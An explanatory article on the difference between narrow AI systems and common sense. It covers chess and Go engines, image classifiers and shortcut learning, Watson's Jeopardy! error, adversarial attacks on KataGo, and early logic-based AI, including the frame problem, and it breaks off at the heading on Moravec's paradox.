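# Narrow AI systems, common sense, and whether specialised systems combine into general ones

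## What is the difference between a narrow system and one with common sense?

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system is a program for one task or a small fixed set of tasks. A chess engine is the usual example. The best engines beat every human player, but no chess engine can answer "A man ordered a steak at a restaurant and left a big tip. What did he eat?" A young child can, and so can the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, although AI systems commonly failed questions of this kind until a few years ago.

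The engine cannot even receive the question, because it accepts text only as a handful of fixed commands. Under the standard that many engines share, described in the article *Universal Chess Interface*, a program sends "position" with a code for the board or a list of moves, then "go", perhaps with a time limit, and the engine returns "bestmove" and a move. In an example from *UCI engine communication*, a manual page for the python-chess programming library, the engine Stockfish gets two seconds and recommends "e2e4", which means moving the piece on square e2 to e4. No command carries a sentence about a restaurant. A programmer could add one, but the numbers inside the engine describe squares, pieces and how good a position is for each side, so the word "steak" would have nothing to connect to, and the output would still be a chess move.

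The question is harder than it looks because the story never mentions eating. A reader has to know that people go to restaurants to eat, that they eat what they order, and that they tip afterwards. When Ray Mooney, who directed the AI laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, put a version of the question to the reporter of Quanta Magazine's *Common Sense Comes Closer to Computers* (2020), the reporter at first did not believe that anything was missing.

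Language models used to be bad at this. In October 2019 Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, asked GPT-2 what you typically start when you drop matches on logs in a fireplace, and according to Quanta Magazine it answered "ick". An article that SwissCognitive reposted in 2021 still listed the steak story among the things the most advanced AI struggled with. Newer models do much better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on elementary questions and puzzles, and the best five got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. This is only indirect evidence about the steak question, but the test was harder. The researchers, who work at Google, built it from seed questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the steak question would probably have been too easy to include.

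### Narrow, general-purpose, common sense, transfer

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples of narrow AI. A narrow system is also called a specialist. A general-purpose model is a single model, usually a large language model, that attempts almost any task it is given in words or images, though it may do some of them badly.

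The difference between the two is a matter of degree. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of biological molecules, as general-purpose because biologists can adapt it to many jobs. On the stricter definition above, it is a specialist because nobody can ask it about an unrelated subject, such as a steak. The classification also depends on which tasks we count. A language model starts with one narrow-sounding training task, predicting text, but people write about nearly everything, so a model that predicts their writing well can attempt a great many tasks. It therefore makes more sense to count the tasks a finished system can attempt than the tasks its developers trained it on.

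Common sense consists of knowledge and reasoning. Common-sense knowledge is what almost everyone knows about everyday objects, people, space and time. The AI researcher Michael Witbrock described it to Quanta Magazine as "broadly reusable background knowledge that's not specific to a particular subject area". Common-sense reasoning uses that knowledge to draw conclusions. In ordinary life, people do this unprompted. For example, nobody who asks about the steak adds a reminder that diners usually eat what they order.

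Two stories in *Minds, brains, and programs*, by the philosopher John Searle (1980), show why we should distinguish common-sense reasoning from common-sense knowledge. In each, a man orders a hamburger. One is very pleased with it and leaves a large tip. The other gets a hamburger burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. We infer that the first man ate his hamburger and the second didn't, although we draw on the same knowledge about restaurants in both cases. Common-sense conclusions are provisional, since one more fact can overturn them.

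Searle took these stories from the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale in the 1970s, whose programs could answer the questions about them by using a stored representation of what people know about restaurants. A narrow system can therefore answer a common-sense question if its builders prepared it for that kind of question. This makes a single right answer about a steak weak evidence of common sense, and much better evidence would be right answers about restaurants, umbrellas, jealous brothers and wet floors from a system that nobody had prepared for each subject separately.

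Transfer is the effect that training on one task has on performance at another. It is positive if training a model to translate French makes it better at Italian, and negative if that training makes it worse at German. A system can have two skills without any transfer between them. For example, a program that puts a chess engine and a Go engine behind the same menu can play both games, but neither engine plays better because the other is there.

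### Networks, language models, reasoning models and agents

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units in layers. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. The weights are learned in training rather than chosen by programmers. The network produces an output for an example, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After enough examples, the first layers of an image network may respond to edges and simple shapes, and the deeper ones to faces or whole objects. Both narrow systems, such as image classifiers, and general ones, such as language models, are usually neural networks.

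A large language model is a big neural network that developers first train to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. They then train it further, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. Many current models also accept images as input.

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. Bengio and colleagues compare models with and without reasoning, using examples adapted from real outputs, on a riddle about something that is dark as night in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and explained at length why that fitted. The reasoning model went through a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, wrote that being up high or getting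 drowned has little to do with how people make or use pencils and candles, and answered "coffee bean". Both models presumably had the facts about coffee, but the extra steps gave the reasoning model more chances to use them.

An agent is a model that acts in steps, using tools and reading the results, rather than answering once. The tools may include a web browser, a file system or a place to run code, and ordinary software passes the model's commands to them. If one of the tools is a chess engine, the agent can send it a position, read back a good move such as "e2e4" and explain the move in English, which the engine cannot do.

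### Breadth, depth and reliability

When people call one system more capable than another, they may mean its breadth (how many tasks it can do), its depth (how well it does them) or its reliability (how consistently it does them). A chess engine has superhuman depth but almost no breadth, while an ordinary seven-year-old can do many things but few of them expertly. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define "capabilities" as which tasks a system can perform and how competently, which covers both breadth and depth, and they list reliability separately.

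Reliability is the difference that tests most easily miss. Suppose a model has probability p of getting a question right on any one attempt, which is its ordinary accuracy, or pass@1. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k attempts succeed, called pass^k, is p^k. If p is 97%, pass@4 is almost 100%, but pass^4 is about 89% and pass^40 is about 30%. These formulas assume that attempts are independent and that every question is equally hard. Real mistakes tend to cluster on particular questions, which brings pass@k and pass^k closer together, so researchers have to measure a real model's pass^k rather than calculate it from p.

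If a model answers an easy question correctly in 97 of 100 attempts, a screenshot of one of the three failures shows that the model is unreliable, but not that it lacks the knowledge. A brilliant answer to a hard question shows depth on that question, though the model may still fail simpler ones. Researchers use the term "jagged intelligence" for strong performance on some hard tasks combined with failure on some easy ones.

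### Descartes on machines that do some things better

The contrast between excellence at one thing and competence at everything is much older than computers. In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined machines that looked and acted as much like people as possible, and proposed two tests for telling them from people. The first was whether they could hold a conversation. A machine might utter words, and even cry out that it was hurt when someone touched it in the right place, but it could not arrange words to suit whatever anyone said to it, as the dullest human being can. The second was whether they could act competently in all situations. Machines might do many things as well as people or better, but they would fail at others, and the failures would show that they did not act from knowledge.

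Descartes wrote that reason "is an universal instrument that is alike available on every occasion", whereas the organs of a machine "need a particular arrangement for each particular action". He argued that life presents too many different occasions for any machine, in practice, to contain an arrangement for each. He also saw that excelling at one task proves little by itself. A clock made only of wheels and weights measures time more exactly than a person can, but people don't conclude from this that it has a mind.

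Descartes's argument fits a chess engine and Schank's restaurant program well. It does not fit a large language model, which uses one set of weights to handle steaks, French verbs and tax forms, without an engineer having to add a separate arrangement of parts for each. Such a model also passes the conversation test as Descartes worded it. He was right, though, that a machine's ability can be very uneven, and that its best performances are a poor guide to the rest.

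(The same part of the *Discourse* mentions "the common sense", *sensus communis*, but in an older meaning: an inner faculty that receives the impressions of the separate senses. It has nothing to do with knowing that diners eat.)

### "Weak AI" is a different idea

Many writers use "weak AI" to mean narrow AI, which causes confusion because Searle used the term for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, for example by letting psychologists state and test their theories precisely. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind and understands the stories it answers questions about. Searle had no objection to weak AI but argued against strong AI. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook that told him which symbols to hand back in response to the ones he was given. He argued that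 his answers might be indistinguishable from a native speaker's even though he understood no Chinese.

Searle's argument against strong AI does not depend on how broad a system is. His main target was Schank's program, which was very narrow, and he objected that supporters of strong AI credited it with real understanding. A model that could answer every everyday question would not have changed his mind, because his argument assumes from the start that the machine's answers are perfect. Tests of common sense measure what a system gets right, so they cannot settle whether Searle was correct. A person can accept or reject his argument without changing any view about what narrow systems can do.

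### Two claims about narrow systems

A common claim at the start of the 2020s was that narrow skill does not bring everyday understanding. Richard Granger, a researcher at Dartmouth College, wrote in *The encroachment of artificial intelligence* that AI excelled at tasks with outcomes fixed in advance, such as winning or losing at chess or Go, but remained markedly inferior to people in common sense. In its modest form, the claim is that a system trained only on chess has no knowledge of anything else. A more ambitious version holds that the methods behind such successes would not lead to common sense, however far engineers pushed them. Granger left that open, writing that it was unclear whether similar approaches would work for more open-ended behaviour.

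The other claim is a prediction that narrow systems will combine into more capable ones. "Combine" can mean two things. Developers can train one network on many tasks, hoping that transfer makes it better at each of them or at tasks it wasn't trained on. Or they can connect separate systems to work on one task, as when a language model calls a chess engine. Such a joined system can improve even if none of its parts learns from the others.

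## Why could a program beat a world champion and know nothing else?

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. People wrote most of Deep Blue's chess knowledge by hand, so it is fairly easy to see what the machine contained. Later champion programs learned their games from experience, and image classifiers learned from labelled photographs, but both were confined to their tasks for much the same reasons.

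### Deep Blue: search and a scoring formula

Deep Blue looked ahead through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on, assuming each side would choose its best move. Suppose a program has two moves. After move A, the opponent's replies lead to positions that the program scores at 3 or −5. After move B, they lead to 1 or 0. The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, so A is worth −5 and B is worth 0. The program therefore plays B. Programmers call this rule minimax. A refinement called alpha-beta search saves a great deal of work. If the program already knows that B is worth 0, and the first reply it checks after A gives −5, it can drop A without checking the other replies.

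No computer can follow every line to the end of a chess game, so at some depth the program stops and scores the position with a formula, the evaluation function. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the usual form. Their example is the engine Stockfish, and they note that Deep Blue's design was very similar:

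v(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s) + …

Here s is the position, each φ measures one feature of it, such as material, pawn structure or king safety, and each w is a weight for how much that feature matters. If a program counted only material, at 5 for a rook and 1 for a pawn, a player who was a rook ahead and two pawns behind would score 5 − 2 = 3.

Deep Blue's builders set out to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, and they added terms for the known weaknesses of chess computers. They combined search and evaluation on 480 custom chips, which together examined about 200 million positions a second. In *Deep Blue* (2001), the designers Campbell, Hoane and Hsu credit the victory to several things, including the chips, the parallel system that ran them, the complex evaluation function, and a strong emphasis on search extensions, which follow some lines of play deeper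 than others.

All of this was knowledge about chess. Although the name "king safety" suggests a wider idea, the program just calculated it from where the pieces stood. The program would have played the same moves if a programmer had renamed it "feature 12".

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero: a network guides the search

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Go has many more possible moves than chess, and programmers never found a handwritten formula that judged positions well enough to beat top players. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. It judged positions using neural networks that DeepMind had trained partly on records of human games. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. Silver and colleagues introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly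 the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

AlphaZero's network takes a position s and produces two outputs, written (p, v) = f(s). The first, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each move, which estimate how likely the search is to favour that move. The second, v, estimates the result as a number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The search uses p to focus on promising moves and v to evaluate positions, as Deep Blue did with its evaluation function.

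The search consists of many short simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows a path of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the value into its record of every move on the path. At each step, as Silver and colleagues put it in words, the simulation takes a move with a low visit count, a high probability and a high average value. The formula, in the form that AlphaGo Zero used, is to pick the move a with the highest

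Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that have tried move a, P(a) is the network's probability for that move, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have done well so far, and the second adds a bonus for moves that have a high probability from the network but have rarely been tried in the search.

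Take a position with three moves after 36 simulations, and let c be 1:

| Move | P(a) | N(a) | Q(a) | Bonus | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 29 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 6 / 30 = 0.12 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.0 | 0.3 × 6 / 6 = 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.1 × 6 / 3 = 0.20 | 0.00 |

Move A has the best average, but the search has already tried it 29 times, so the next simulation goes to B. If that simulation returns 0.6, B's average rises to 0.1 and its total to about 0.36, and B gets the next simulation too. If it returns −0.6, B's total falls to about 0.16 and the search goes back to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

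This kind of search is far more selective than Deep Blue's. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for the version of Stockfish it played.

### How self-play trains the network

At the start of training the network's weights are random, so its probabilities and values are worthless. The program plays games against itself anyway, using the search for both sides. The rules of the game settle who won. For every position in a game, training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error

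(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. In the first term, z is the final result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the network gave a position 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. In the second term, π(a) is the share of simulations that the search gave to move a, and the term is smallest when the network's own probabilities match those shares.

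Self-play works because the search usually finds better moves than the network would suggest without it. Training brings the network's suggestions closer to the search's results, so each new search starts from a better network. In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, and it overtook Stockfish after about four hours.

### Nothing in the numbers refers to anything beyond the board

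The chess network's entire input is 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares. Most record where each kind of piece stands now, where it stood over the previous seven steps, and whether a position has repeated. The other seven give the player's colour, the number of moves so far, who may still castle, and how long the game has gone without progress. The network outputs v and a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves, with illegal moves set to zero.

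A person would probably treat a game against Kasparov differently from a game against a tearful six-year-old whose parents are hoping she will win one, even if the same moves came up in both. AlphaZero's network cannot, because it receives exactly the same numbers both times and therefore produces the same output. Those numbers describe only the game, so a fire in the building would not change the output either.

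One might still wonder whether the weights hold some knowledge of the world that the program simply has no chance to use. They could only have picked it up in training, and the training consisted of board positions, search results and final scores. Nothing in those depended on children, fires or steaks, so no adjustment to the weights could have made them track such things. (A language model that has learned chess from written games is a different case, since the same weights have also learned from text about fires.)

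### One algorithm, three networks

The AlphaZero algorithm is a general game player, but none of the networks it produced is. Silver and colleagues used the same method for all three games, with almost no game-specific tuning, but trained a separate network for each. Each network then played a 100-game match against a leading program.

| Game | Input | Possible moves | Self-play games | Match result |
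| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 119 grids, 8 × 8 | 4,672 | 44 million | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 362 grids, 9 × 9 | 11,259 | 24 million | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 17 grids, 19 × 19 | 362 | 21 million | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero (after three days' training) |

AlphaZero started learning each game from random weights. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) observes that this was not transfer in the strict sense, since a trained shogi network cannot play Go well. As built, the shogi network could not accept a Go board as input, because the two games use a different number of input grids, and the grids differ in size. A person who learns Go after shogi already knows what an opponent is, that players take turns, and that a small sacrifice now may bring an advantage later.

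The algorithm is also limited because it needs the exact rules, both to work out what position follows each move and to score the game at the end, and it needs to play millions of games. These requirements are easy to meet in chess, shogi and Go, but not in a restaurant, where a diner has no list of legal moves, no program can calculate exactly what will happen if he leaves without paying, and there is no final score. Granger's remark that AI excelled where outcomes were fixed in advance fits AlphaZero precisely. Its success showed for the first time that one method could master several games with no human examples, but it did not show how the method could learn about restaurants.

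### Image classifiers: a score for every label

An image classifier is narrow in a similar way, although its input comes from the outside world. It takes in a grid of numbers for the colours of the pixels, and it gives a score to every label on a list that its developers fixed before training. ImageNet, the best-known collection of training photographs, is commonly used with a list of 1,000 labels. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

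probability of label i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all labels)

Suppose a toy classifier has only the labels "cat", "dog" and "car". If a photograph gets scores of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. Before rounding, the formula always makes them add up to 100%, so the classifier must divide the whole 100% among cat, dog and car even if the photograph shows a teapot.

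The labels are only positions on the list. If the developers replaced the word "cat" with "label 1" throughout the training data, they would get the same network. The network learns something about how cats look, and some of its units may respond to fur or pointed ears. But nothing in its training depends on whether cats drink milk, dislike baths or can be in two rooms at once, so the label has no connection to that knowledge, which comes from the person reading "cat" on the screen.

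### Shortcut learning

A classifier may not even learn what things look like in the way its accuracy suggests. Training rewards any cue that leads to the right label, including cues that have little to do with what people mean by that label. Researchers call reliance on such cues shortcut learning.

The classic demonstration comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small filters all over a picture, and was the dominant type of network for image recognition at the time. The researchers used software to give the shape of one object the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and had people and networks classify the pictures. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reviews the results. People went almost exclusively by shape and answered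 "cat", while the networks more often answered "elephant". Of the networks' answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 57.1% to 82.8% matched the texture, depending on the network's design. The people had to answer quickly, so they had little time to reason about what such a strange picture was meant to be.

Training can lead to this because elephant skin nearly always comes with an elephant in ordinary photographs. A network that detects the skin gets the label right, so training does little to make it learn the outline. The skin and the elephant also appear together in ordinary test photographs, so testing on them does not reveal the shortcut. The researchers had to separate shape from texture to find it.

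Other experiments point to the same weakness without mixing two objects. In one, researchers kept small pieces of an outline intact but broke up the overall shape. Human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks kept giving the same labels. When the researchers altered the fine detail of the edges but not the overall shape, people had no difficulty, but the networks no longer labelled the objects correctly. The networks had apparently learned how nearby edges fit together, not what the whole object looked like.

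### The 2026 shape study

Those experiments used older networks, so they don't show whether newer ones have the same problem. In September 2026, a group led by Biyu He at New York University, with Mugihiko Kato as first author, published a much larger comparison in the journal *iScience*. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), the group tested people and more than 200 networks with widely varying designs and training methods on 240 images from 48 everyday categories. The group turned some images into solid black silhouettes, which kept only the overall shape. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no visible outline. In a third kind, many small objects filled the picture, which kept the details but destroyed the usual outline.

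None of the networks reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, but a network could miss that demanding standard and still be good at recognising shapes. The silhouette results are stronger evidence of a weakness, because the networks did consistently worse than people whenever recognition depended on the overall outline alone. Some of the mistakes were far off, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Mensch besser als KI* (2026) mentions cats that were identified as "crossword puzzle". The sample included many different networks, so the weakness is very unlikely to be specific to one design.

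In a separate experiment, reported in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, people identified objects by their shape in 87% of trials when the pictures had conflicting textures and no shading to suggest depth. Five of the best networks did so in 35%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers told people whether to go by shape or by texture, but gave the networks no such instruction and measured how much probability they assigned to each answer. This cannot explain the whole difference, however, because the networks matched either the shape or the texture in only about 61% of trials. They would still have been well behind people if all those answers had counted as correct.

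Researchers disagree about whether this can be fixed. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks (those in which information passes only from input to output) have a texture bias because of their architecture, and that more data or more varied data will not fix it. The 2018 paper is some evidence against the strongest version of this claim, because retraining a network on pictures with altered textures increased its shape bias and improved its accuracy. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, trained networks on sequences of images of a scene from several viewpoints, together with information about how the viewer moved. These networks matched human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception, which the researchers say no earlier model had done. Perceiving an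 object's three-dimensional form is a different task from naming a silhouette, so this result does not contradict He's study, but it does suggest that the weakness belongs to networks that learn from separate labelled photographs, not to neural networks in general.

General-purpose models that accept images also have uneven abilities. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing the lengths of lines.

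### Watson and the city of Toronto

Unlike chess engines and image classifiers, which have little or no contact with language, IBM's Watson worked with it extensively. In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, on clues about almost any subject. Its knowledge was broad, but its only task was to give a short answer to each clue.

The final clue of the first game, in the category "U.S. Cities", asked for a city whose largest airport was named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest was named after a battle of that war. Watson answered "What is Toronto?????" The correct answer was Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare and Midway.

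A person might work out the answer by going through large American cities and recalling the names of their airports. Watson instead ran more than 100 algorithms on each clue to find the most likely answer, CTV News reported. It combined their results into a level of confidence and, as IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* explains, pressed the buzzer only if that level was high enough. The whole process took about three seconds. Every contestant has to answer in the final round, so Watson gave its best candidate, and the five question marks meant that its confidence was very low.

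Watson treated the category name "U.S. Cities" as one weak piece of evidence among many, whereas a viewer would have taken it to rule Toronto out. David Ferrucci, who led the project, explained why in an analysis that eWeek reported. Category names in *Jeopardy!* often only hint at the kind of answer required, so Watson tended to give them little weight. It would have given American cities more weight if the clue itself had contained the words "U.S. city". Several American towns are also named Toronto, and the Canadian city's baseball team plays in the American League, so Watson's sources contained real links between "Toronto" and America.

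Watson therefore checked how well each candidate fitted the evidence overall, but did not require the answer to fit the category. A programmer could have prevented this mistake by adding a rule to exclude every city outside the United States. But a general rule that the answer must belong to the category would have lost Watson points on other clues, where the category was a pun or a loose theme. Human contestants read the category and the clue together and can usually tell whether to take the category literally, whereas Watson had only a general policy that was sensible on average but wrong for this clue.

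Watson did estimate its own confidence well. It bet only $947, so the mistake hardly mattered, and it finished the game far ahead.

### Beating a superhuman Go program with bad Go

The failures described so far came from outside the task or from its edges. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) showed that a superhuman program can also have serious gaps inside its own game.

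Researchers targeted KataGo, a leading Go program that, much like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with tree search and learns by self-play. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Human amateurs could beat the adversary, so it did not win by being a better Go player.

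In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In the most effective attack, the adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not treat the ring as in danger until it is too late to save it, and loses a huge number of stones at once. More thinking time does not reliably help. A strong version of this adversary could beat KataGo even when KataGo used up to ten million simulations per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and used it to convincingly beat a range of superhuman programs without a computer's help.

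Self-play is a plausible explanation. A program trained this way gets a lot of practice in the positions that arise when two copies of it play each other. If neither copy tends to build large rings and attack them, the network gets little feedback about rings, and its value estimates there may be badly wrong without ever causing it to lose a game. The search relies on those estimates, so it can run millions of simulations on the wrong moves.

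KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the developer added positions from two further attacks in February 2024, and that the researchers then retrained one of their older adversaries against the strengthened program. The retrained adversary learned another version of the ring attack, with a bigger and more oblong ring, and won 56% of its games against KataGo at 65,536 visits per move. The researchers tested three kinds of defence: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some of them stopped the known attacks, but none held up against newly trained attackers.

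The drop from over 97% to 56% suggests that the extra training made KataGo harder to exploit, although the two figures come from different adversaries and settings. But 56% is still surprisingly high for such a crude strategy against a program that no human can beat in a normal game.

Human experts have blind spots too. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a DeepMind study of AlphaZero's chess, makes this comparison. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then the world champion, overlooked a checkmate in one move in a game against the program Deep Fritz, and nobody concluded that he did not understand chess. KataGo's attackers also had an advantage that no player has in a human match, because they could practise against a frozen copy of their opponent for as long as they liked. If someone could do that to a grandmaster, erasing the grandmaster's memory after each game, they might well find a trick that worked every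 time. Optical illusions show that people make some mistakes that others can trigger repeatedly.

This is a good reply to the claim that a single gap proves a complete lack of understanding, but it is less convincing as an argument that the two kinds of gap are alike. Kramnik's oversight was a lapse that his next opponent could not count on him to repeat, whereas the attack on KataGo worked in game after game. People can also usually repair a weakness once someone explains it to them. A Go player who hears that large rings of stones can be captured can start watching for them in the next game, including rings of a shape that nobody has mentioned. KataGo could not use an explanation, so its developer had to retrain it on examples, and it still lost again to a ring of a different shape.

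## Why was everyday knowledge so hard to write into a machine?

KataGo cannot learn from a piece of advice the way a human Go player can. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wanted a program that people could improve just by telling it things. He called it the Advice Taker and presented the idea at a conference in Teddington, near London, in December 1958. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) described a program that would hold facts as sentences in formal logic and deduce conclusions from them. If a conclusion was an instruction, the program would carry it out.

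### Getting to the airport

In McCarthy's main example, a man sits at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. Slightly simplified, the program starts with these facts:

- at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home)
- at(home, county), at(airport, county)
- walkable(home), drivable(county)
- want(at(I, airport))

It also has general rules. If x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. If two places are inside a walkable area and I am at one of them, I can walk to the other. The rule for driving is similar, except that I must be in the car and the car must be at the starting point. After I go somewhere, I am there.

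The desk and the car are both at home, and home is walkable, so I can walk from the desk to the car. Home and the airport are both in the county, which is drivable, so I can then drive to the airport. Together, the two steps achieve what I want, so the program concludes do(go(desk, car, walking)).

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said in the published *Discussion of the Paper* that McCarthy's paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He pointed out that a taxi might be cheaper, or that the man might cancel his flight. The premises also left out the time of the flight, the distance and the speed of the car. But his main objection was that McCarthy had chosen the premises himself. A machine with millions of facts would have to find the dozen or so that mattered, and Bar-Hillel did not believe that any program could do this for every problem.

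McCarthy replied that he had meant the example as a way to study the reasoning, not as a practical travel planner. He also defended the use of general rules, because 100 known places in the county make 4,950 pairs, and nobody remembers a separate fact about driving between each pair. He agreed that real problems would need a more complex model, but he thought the simple one already contained the conceptual difficulties. He expected the rest to be easy to add once those were solved, but researchers found over the next few decades that it was not.

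### The box was in the pen

Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation, and he had an example of his own. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, imagined a little boy called John who is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The story continues: "The box was in the pen." A translator into French has to decide whether this is a pen for writing or a playpen. Any reader can tell, and Bar-Hillel said that the reason was our knowledge of how big these things are. Spelled out more fully, the reader needs something like this:

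- "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children.
- A solid object that is inside another has to fit inside it.
- A toy box is far too big for a writing pen but fits easily into a playpen.
- Small children play in playpens and leave their toys there.
- The story is about ordinary objects, not magic ones.

This looks manageable until somebody changes the story.

| Change | Likely meaning of "pen" | What the reader also needs to know |
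| --- | --- | --- |
| The ink was in the pen | Writing pen | Ink is a liquid, and writing pens hold it |
| John's parents keep pigs, and the box smells awful | Pigpen | Pigs live in pens, pigs smell, and smells rub off |
| John is a spy, and the box holds microfilm | Writing pen | Some boxes are tiny, and spies hide things in everyday objects |
| John can see the box but has to wait for his father to get it | Playpen | Playpens have bars or netting, small children cannot climb over the sides, and adults can reach in |

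Nearby words help a program work out what an ambiguous word means, but they don't always settle it. Bar-Hillel noted that a program might translate "pen" as *plume*, a writing pen, whenever "inkstand" appeared next to it. This rule works for "The pen was in the inkstand" but fails for "The inkstand was in the pen", which contains the same words but uses "pen" to mean an enclosure.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone should give the machine the missing knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, and even that would not be enough. If we know that a room has exactly eight chairs, we also know that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on forever. We cannot have stored all these facts, so we must work them out when we need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the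 same. Bar-Hillel concluded that translation programs would need human editors for the foreseeable future, and he was right for several decades. His claim that no "imaginable" program could choose the right meaning of "pen" was too strong.

### What an action leaves unchanged

Even when researchers kept to a handful of objects, they had trouble getting a program to infer what an action leaves unchanged, which people do almost without noticing. Suppose a program has two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. Someone paints a red chair blue, then carries it from the house into the garden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses an example like this to show that the program can deduce where the chair is, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule states that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

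A programmer can add the missing rules, which logicians call frame axioms. One might state that moving an object does not change its colour. But most actions leave most things unchanged, so M actions and N properties require nearly M × N such axioms. A modest program with 100 actions and 50 properties would need almost 5,000, nearly all of them too obvious for a person to bother stating. The frame problem, in its original form, is how to avoid writing all these axioms.

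The obvious solution is a general rule that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise. Ordinary logic cannot express this rule, because a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. For example, "all birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" imply that Tweety flies. Learning that Tweety is a penguin, and so cannot fly, produces a contradiction but does not remove the earlier conclusion. The program needs a default, which is a conclusion it holds until it learns of an exception.

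McCarthy's method, called circumscription, was to write the rule with an escape clause:

bird(x) and not abnormal(x) → flies(x)

penguin(x) → abnormal(x)

The program then treats as few things as possible as abnormal. Given only that Tweety is a bird, it infers that Tweety flies. If it is then given the fact that Tweety is a penguin, it treats Tweety as abnormal and withdraws the conclusion.

When reasoning about actions, the program treats changes as abnormal, so it selects the story with the fewest unexplained changes. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed how this can fail. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. We expect Fred to die, which is one exception to the rule that things stay as they are. But in another story the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives, which also involves one exception. The simple method gives no basis for choosing the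 first story over the second. Logicians found ways around this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

A wider problem remained, which was how a robot should update its beliefs after it acts. If it takes a cup out of a cupboard, the cup has moved and the teapot has not, but any spoon in the cup has moved too. The robot cannot recheck everything it believes after every movement, so it should consider only what is relevant. Deciding what is relevant, however, raised the same question Bar-Hillel had asked about the airport.

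### Moravec's paradox

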